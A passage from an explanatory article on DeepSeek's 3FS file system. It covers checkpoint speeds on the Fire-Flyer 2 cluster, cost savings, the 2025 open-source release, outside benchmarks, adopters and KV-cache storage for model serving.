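If 8 TB/s is divided equally among 1,250 GPU servers, each gets 6.4 GB/s. That is about 12 times the speed of an SSD that, at 530 MB/s, was too slow to keep up with the image models in Microsoft's tests. It is also nearly 500 times the rate at which Meta's entire cluster used text to train Llama 3. The capacity was useful because Fire-Flyer 2 ran many jobs at once, including some on images.

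### Saving a model every five minutes

For language models, the speed of 3FS was more useful for checkpoints. An and colleagues describe a checkpoint manager that copies the parameters and optimizer state from the GPUs to the server's main memory. Training then continues while the manager writes the copy to 3FS in chunks. The manager records where it put each tensor (a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer), so a restarted job can find it quickly.

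The manager uses a batch write interface that reaches more than 10 GiB/s per node (apparently per GPU server). It typically saves every five minutes, so a hardware failure erases at most about five minutes of work.

The paper doesn't give the size of a checkpoint, but at 16 bytes per parameter, the estimate that Lockwood uses, a model with 16 billion parameters would have a 256 GB checkpoint.

On 40 GPUs, each of the five servers must save 51 GB. That fits easily in its 512 GB of memory, and writing it at 10 GiB/s takes 4.8 seconds. On 640 GPUs, each of the 80 servers saves only 3.2 GB, which takes 0.3 seconds. An and colleagues trained their own model of this size, DeepSeekMoE-16B, and measured 79.6 seconds per step on 40 GPUs and 6.5 seconds on 640. Five minutes of lost work would therefore be fewer than four steps on 40 GPUs and about 46 on 640.

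3FS could not sustain this write speed for the whole cluster at once. With two copies of each chunk, one storage server receives the data from the client and then sends it to the other server in the chain, so the storage servers receive every byte twice. Their network cards can receive 9 TB/s in total, which limits client writes to 4.5 TB/s, enough for about 420 GPU servers at 10 GiB/s each, or a third of the cluster. The limit would seldom matter, since most jobs save at different times and finish saving in seconds.

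The value of frequent saving depended on how often jobs failed. NVLink errors were the most common GPU error on Fire-Flyer 2, with 5,521 in a year, or about 15 a day. If every one of them stopped a 640-GPU job halfway between two saves, which is surely an exaggeration, repeating the lost work would take about 400 GPU-hours a day with saves every five minutes. That is less than 0.2% of the cluster's time, compared with 2% for hourly saves. Finding the faulty server and restarting the job would take extra time in both cases.

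The periodic saves in the illustration average less than 1 GB/s, so speed matters more when GPUs have to wait. High-Flyer's scheduler, the HAI Platform, regularly interrupts jobs to let others run. An interrupted job has to save a checkpoint before releasing its GPUs and load it before resuming. An and colleagues report that loading also takes a few seconds.

They also write that the periodic saves finish "without impacting the training process", but they do not publish a measurement. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training the Apertus language models on a Swiss supercomputer, reports a small but measurable drop in training speed while checkpoints were written in the background. That supercomputer has a different storage system, so Fire-Flyer 2 may not have slowed down in the same way. But a save at 10 GiB/s uses 43% of the bandwidth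 of a GPU server's only network card, so a brief slowdown seems likely. Even if training stopped completely for the 4.8 seconds in the illustration, the loss would be 1.6% of each five-minute interval.

### How much of the saving came from 3FS

3FS had little direct effect on the figures reported for Fire-Flyer 2, which reached 80% of the DGX-A100's performance at half the price and 60% of the power, although Tom's Hardware presents the file system as a crucial part of that system. The performance figure comes from matrix multiplication, which reads no files. The power figure compares GPU servers with each other. The price table covers GPU servers and the network but omits the storage servers and their 2,880 SSDs.

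Of the 11,400 units of money that High-Flyer saved compared with the DGX-A100 cluster, 7,750 came from cheaper GPU servers and 3,650 from the smaller network. 3FS contributed to the network saving because its request-to-send control helped storage and training share one network. That network cost 350 units. An and colleagues don't give the cost of a separate storage network, but their figures suggest that one of the same size would have added roughly 3% to the total price, plus the cost of another network card in each GPU server. Most of the network saving came from using one card per server for traffic between GPUs, compared with eight in the DGX design.

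The paper measures what some other parts of the software contributed. For example, training the image model VGG16 with HFReduce took about half as long as with PyTorch's standard method and NCCL. The paper has no such comparison for 3FS, so 3FS's share of the cluster's savings is unknown. To measure it, High-Flyer would have had to run the same jobs on the same drives and network with another file system, such as BeeGFS, and compare training times.

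3FS may well have made it practical to give each GPU server only one network card. But request-to-send control was nine years old when High-Flyer built the cluster, and another file system with the same control might have worked too.

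## The February 2025 release, outside tests and later use

During its Open Source Week in late February 2025, DeepSeek published parts of its internal software on five consecutive days. It released 3FS on the fifth day, according to ChainCatcher's *DeepSeek open sources and releases 3FS*. The release included the source code, design notes and a setup guide. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the software, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

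DeepSeek also released smallpond, a tool for processing large datasets stored on 3FS. It builds on DuckDB, a database engine that runs inside a program on a single machine. smallpond splits a dataset into partitions and runs DuckDB on many of them at once. In an example from the introduction to *smallpond*, the user splits a table of share prices into three partitions by ticker symbol. All the prices of one share end up in the same partition, so a machine can find that share's lowest price without data from the other partitions. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded no change to smallpond's code between 5 March and early June 2025.

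### Sorting 110.5 TiB

DeepSeek tested smallpond and 3FS together on GraySort, a benchmark of how fast a system sorts a very large set of records. DeepSeek used 25 storage servers, each with two 400 Gbit/s network cards, and 50 compute servers, each with 192 processor cores, 2.2 TiB of memory and one 200 Gbit/s network card.

The sort had two phases. The compute servers first read all the records and divided them into 8,192 partitions by the first bits of their keys. They then loaded each partition, about 13.8 GiB on average, sorted it in memory and wrote it back. Every key in one partition comes before every key in the next, so the sorted partitions form a sorted dataset when placed end to end. The job took 30 minutes and 14 seconds.

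For comparison, Databricks won the annual Sort Benchmark competition in 2014 with Spark, a widely used data-processing system, and Tencent won in 2016.

| | Data sorted | Time | Speed | Servers | Speed per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks, 2014 | 100 TB | 23 min | 4.3 TB/min | 207 | 21 GB/min |
| Tencent, 2016 | 100 TB | 2.2 min | 44.8 TB/min | 512 | 88 GB/min |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | 121.5 TB | 30 min | 4.0 TB/min | 75 | 54 GB/min |

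DeepSeek's result was not a record, because Tencent had sorted 11 times as fast nine years earlier, and each of its servers was also faster. Bhayani (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek open-sourced their high-performance distributed file system optimized for AI* that DeepSeek's sort beat Spark by at least a factor of two. That is true per server when compared with Spark's 2014 result, which ran on much older machines, but Spark's total speed was slightly higher.

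The sort result is also weak evidence of 3FS's limits. Each phase reads and writes the whole dataset, so the compute servers read 243 TB in total, an average of 134 GB/s, though their network cards could have received 1,250 GB/s. The bottleneck may have been the processors, smallpond or the SSDs' write speed, and DeepSeek doesn't say which. Unlike the read stress test on 180 servers, the sort does show that 3FS can support a long job that writes as much as it reads.

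### Reading KV caches at 40 GiB/s

DeepSeek's other new result was a peak of 40 GiB/s for reading KV caches. This appears to be the speed of a single node, although DeepSeek's description of the chart, "the read throughput of all KVCache clients", sounds like a total for the whole cluster. ChainCatcher's summary of the announcement gives it as a single-node speed, which is consistent with the hardware. DeepSeek later added that each client had one 400 Gbit/s network card, which can carry 50 GB/s, and 40 GiB/s (43 GB/s) is 86% of that. As a cluster total, 40 GiB/s would be unimpressive, because one storage server in the sorting test had network capacity of more than twice that speed.

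Zhao and colleagues put the KV cache of DeepSeek-V3 at about 70 KB per token. At the peak speed, a client could load the cache for a 100,000-token conversation in about 0.16 seconds. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) notes that 3FS does not place data directly in GPU memory, so the cache would still have to pass through the server's main memory to reach the GPU.

### Tests on other hardware

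DeepSeek ran all these tests itself. Henry Zhu, a student who blogs as maknee, began with estimates based on hardware specifications, then checked DeepSeek's claims in a second post and ran 3FS in a third. The third post, *Network Storage and Scaling Characteristics of a Distributed Filesystem*, used two clusters far smaller than DeepSeek's. The newer one had five servers, each with one NVMe SSD for data and a 100 Gbit/s network card. The older one had 18 servers with slower SATA SSDs and 25 Gbit/s cards. 3FS kept three copies of the data.

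On the newer cluster, maknee measured the drives and the network separately, predicted how 3FS would perform with 1 MB blocks, and compared the predictions with the results.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Read speed | 11.5 GB/s | 10.3 GB/s |
| Write speed | 2.1 GB/s | 1.8 GB/s |
| Average delay of a read | 0.48 ms | 1.09 ms |
| Average delay of a write | 1.38 ms | 2.55 ms |

Reads came within 10% of what the network card could actually carry, so the network was the bottleneck, as it was on Fire-Flyer 2. Writes ran at close to the speed of one drive, because every drive in a chain has to write all the data that passes through it. 3FS roughly doubled the delays, adding 0.6 ms to a read according to the table. The figure of about 1 ms given for this addition in maknee's summary is the delay of the whole read. Delays were much longer under heavy load, when the slowest 1% of reads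 took at least 194 ms and the slowest 1% of writes took more than a second.

Ordinary access through FUSE had lower latency than USRBIO at the same throughput. FUSE mainly slows small reads, which makes this result less surprising.

The tests on the older cluster measured small reads, which DeepSeek's results did not cover. With 4 KB blocks on five servers, 3FS delivered about 1 GB/s, or roughly 244,000 reads per second. A single drive reached 250 MB/s, so if all five drives held data, 3FS achieved about 80% of their combined speed. That is a good result, though NVMe drives would put much more strain on the software.

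With all 18 servers, reads reached 2.35 GB/s with 1 MB blocks and 2.5 GB/s with 4 MB blocks. The drives could have supplied 5.4 GB/s, but a single 25 Gbit/s network card seems to have capped the total. The results are therefore weak evidence for maknee's conclusion that performance scales reasonably with the number of servers. Testing how 3FS scales would take many clients reading at once.

Beyond a certain load, the throughput of 3FS on the older cluster fell sharply, while a local drive's held steady. The drop remains unexplained and might come from maknee's settings. High-Flyer designed 3FS to keep many requests pending, so a drop under such load could matter in practice.

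Engineers at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, also compared 3FS with two of the company's own file systems in *How 3FS, vePFS, and CloudFS Stack Up in AI Training Workloads*. The comparison covers both metadata and file contents. Volcano Engine sells storage, so it has an interest in the outcome.

### Ceph and MLPerf

Tom's Hardware compared the 180-server read test with an early 2024 Ceph test in which 68 servers reached 1.1 TB/s. 3FS's raw throughput was more than six times as high, but its cluster was much larger. Each Ceph server had ten SSDs and two 100 Gbit/s network cards.

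| | 3FS | Ceph |
|---|---|---|
| Total read speed | 7.3 TB/s | 1.1 TB/s |
| Storage servers | 180 | 68 |
| Per server | 40 GB/s | 16 GB/s |
| Per SSD | 2.5 GB/s | 1.6 GB/s |
| Share of network capacity | 81% | 65% |

Most of the gap comes from the hardware. Relative to its network, 3FS was about 25% faster, while training jobs were also using the network. That is a real advantage for a system tuned to large reads over RDMA, but it is much smaller than the headline difference. Bhayani's comparison with Amazon's S3 storage service, which he puts at about 5 TiB/s, can't be adjusted for hardware because he doesn't give the hardware for S3.

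A standard benchmark would give stronger evidence of 3FS's speed. MLPerf Storage, run by the industry group MLCommons, tests storage systems on simulated AI workloads, and version 3.0 added a KV-cache test in September 2026. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* counts 143 results from 19 organisations but doesn't mention 3FS among the leading systems. StorageNewsletter's *MLCommons Releases New MLPerf Storage v3.0 Benchmark Results* lists 11 first-time participants, and DeepSeek isn't one of them. StorageReview points out that absence doesn't indicate how fast a system is, since large vendors such as VAST Data and WEKA didn't take part either.

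For one of the entries, UBIX, a storage company, used three servers, each with 16 SSDs of 15.36 TB, the same number and size as in Fire-Flyer 2's storage servers. Its system read training data at 454 GiB/s, or about 163 GB/s per server, four times the per-server rate of 3FS. But each UBIX server had four 400 Gbit/s network cards and used 81% of their capacity, the same share as 3FS. The workloads differ, so the match is partly coincidence. Still, by 2026 a buyer could get similar efficiency from a commercial product.

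### Praise and doubts

Tom's Hardware expected 3FS to become popular with enthusiasts and companies. Bhayani was most impressed by the KV-cache result, which he called a fourfold improvement on Nvidia's 10 to 20 GiB/s. By his own numbers the improvement is two- to fourfold, and he doesn't say which Nvidia system he means.

Volcano Engine's engineers say the 3FS team was trying to build the best file system for DeepSeek's own work, not the best one for everyone. This is a fair answer to the objection that DeepSeek reinvented what Lustre, WekaFS and others already offered. It also gives other organisations a reason to hesitate before adopting 3FS, because their work may be different.

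3FS's metadata performance is particularly uncertain because neither DeepSeek's stress test nor maknee's benchmarks measure how many file creations and deletions it can handle. The only evidence DeepSeek has published is a chart of how fast it removes old KV-cache data. A site with many millions of small files would need to test metadata performance before adopting 3FS.

Perhaps few sites need 3FS for training. A small team can follow Lockwood's advice and keep its training text on the GPU servers' own SSDs, so that it does not have to run an RDMA network, a FoundationDB cluster or the storage servers. 3FS is easier to justify where many jobs share large datasets, or where a service has to keep far more KV-cache data than fits in memory.

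### Who uses it

Several Chinese companies have published software or instructions for 3FS. Huawei's Kunpeng division wrote a deployment guide, Tencent provides ready-made images for building 3FS on its versions of Linux, and the GPU maker MetaX hosts a copy of the code with DeepSeek's original introduction. This shows interest in 3FS, but not that the companies store their own data on it.

Alibaba Cloud's Tair team built a control system for 3FS on Kubernetes, the standard software for managing programs across many servers. According to Alibaba Cloud, the system can install 3FS with one click, repair failures automatically, add or remove capacity, and keep several clusters separate. Without it, an administrator has to configure each service and generate the chain table with a script.

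The team also helped build HiCache, part of SGLang, a popular open-source program for running language models. HiCache stores KV caches first in GPU memory, then in the server's main memory, and finally in 3FS. Alibaba Cloud reports that the share of cached data Novita AI, a model-hosting company, could reuse rose from 40% to 80% when it adopted HiCache in production. Alibaba Cloud doesn't say that Novita AI used all three layers, so the report confirms production use of HiCache but not of 3FS.

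Alibaba Cloud chose a different design for one of its own commercial services. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a KV cache that pairs memory with cloud block storage on the same virtual machine, so most data moves between the two without crossing the network. The paper calls traffic between machines "extremely scarce and expensive" in a cloud. 3FS, by contrast, is designed for a fast network with spare capacity, which DeepSeek has in its own data centres.

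The clearest outside report of production use comes from Mashang Consumer Finance, a Chinese lender. In an article on BestHub, its engineers, the Instant Consumer Technology Team, describe a deployment with four storage and four compute machines, far smaller than DeepSeek's cluster of 180 storage servers. Other companies may well use 3FS without writing about it.

The official project was still active in May 2026. On 9 May, RepoPilot's *deepseek-ai/3FS* (2026) listed at least 38 contributors and a change made two days earlier. In April, HubLens's *3FS* page showed a count of 9,806, apparently the project's GitHub stars, which measure attention more than use.

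3FS relied on a standard C++ shuffling function whose results differ between compiler versions, a fault that can appear once other people build the software. In a later warning, DeepSeek tells administrators to choose one version of the shuffle and keep it for the life of the cluster, probably because a client that shuffled a file's list of chains differently would look for chunks on the wrong chain.

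### Prompts on disk

DeepSeek is still by far the largest known user of 3FS, and by 2026 it was using the system heavily to serve its models. It had started using it for this before the February 2025 release. An and colleagues describe 3FS-KV, a layer on top of 3FS that lets programs store values under keys, pass messages through queues, or save whole objects. DeepSeek used 3FS-KV for the on-disk context caching that it introduced for paying customers in August 2024.

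When a prompt arrives, DeepSeek's service checks whether it starts with the same tokens as an earlier one. If so, it loads the key and value vectors for the shared part from SSDs and computes only the rest. The match has to start at the first token, because each token's vectors depend on all the tokens before it. Long conversations benefit most, since every new message arrives with the whole conversation so far. DeepSeek charged a tenth of the normal price for cached input. In the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, the day it released 3FS, its service received 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion, or 56%, were in the disk cache.

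KV caches suit 3FS well. The service writes them once and may read them many times from different machines. If one is lost, the service only has to compute it again.

AI agents then made the caches much larger. An agent may work for hours and call many tools, and its context grows with every step. zartbot (2026) writes in *DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash* that the resulting demand for GPU memory and SSD storage is the main reason DeepSeek designed its V4.1-Flash model around a smaller KV cache. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* that the model needs an eighth of the SSD storage, apparently compared with its predecessor.

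박정환 (2026), in *DeepInfer*, cites a DeepSeek document that puts the 3FS store for KV caches at about 100 PiB. That is about 113 PB, or two and a half times the raw capacity of all the SSDs in Fire-Flyer 2's storage servers. zartbot gives the size of V4.1-Flash's cache as 890 bytes, apparently per token. At that size, 100 PiB could hold the cache for about 127 trillion tokens, or half as many if the 100 PiB includes a second copy of the data. One DeepSeek cluster processes 155 trillion tokens a day, but many of those repeat earlier text and need no new space. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 KB per token, so the same store would hold only 1.6 trillion of its tokens.

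The document accompanied DeepSeek's release on 20 October 2026 of DeepInfer, the software that runs V4.1-Flash in the company's own service. The release covers only offline use, in which a program works through a batch of prompts. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that DeepSeek held back the code that manages KV caches because it is too closely tied to the company's internal systems, and described the design in a blog post instead. Outside companies can therefore run the file system that holds DeepSeek's caches, but they have to write their own software to manage the caches or use a substitute such as HiCache.
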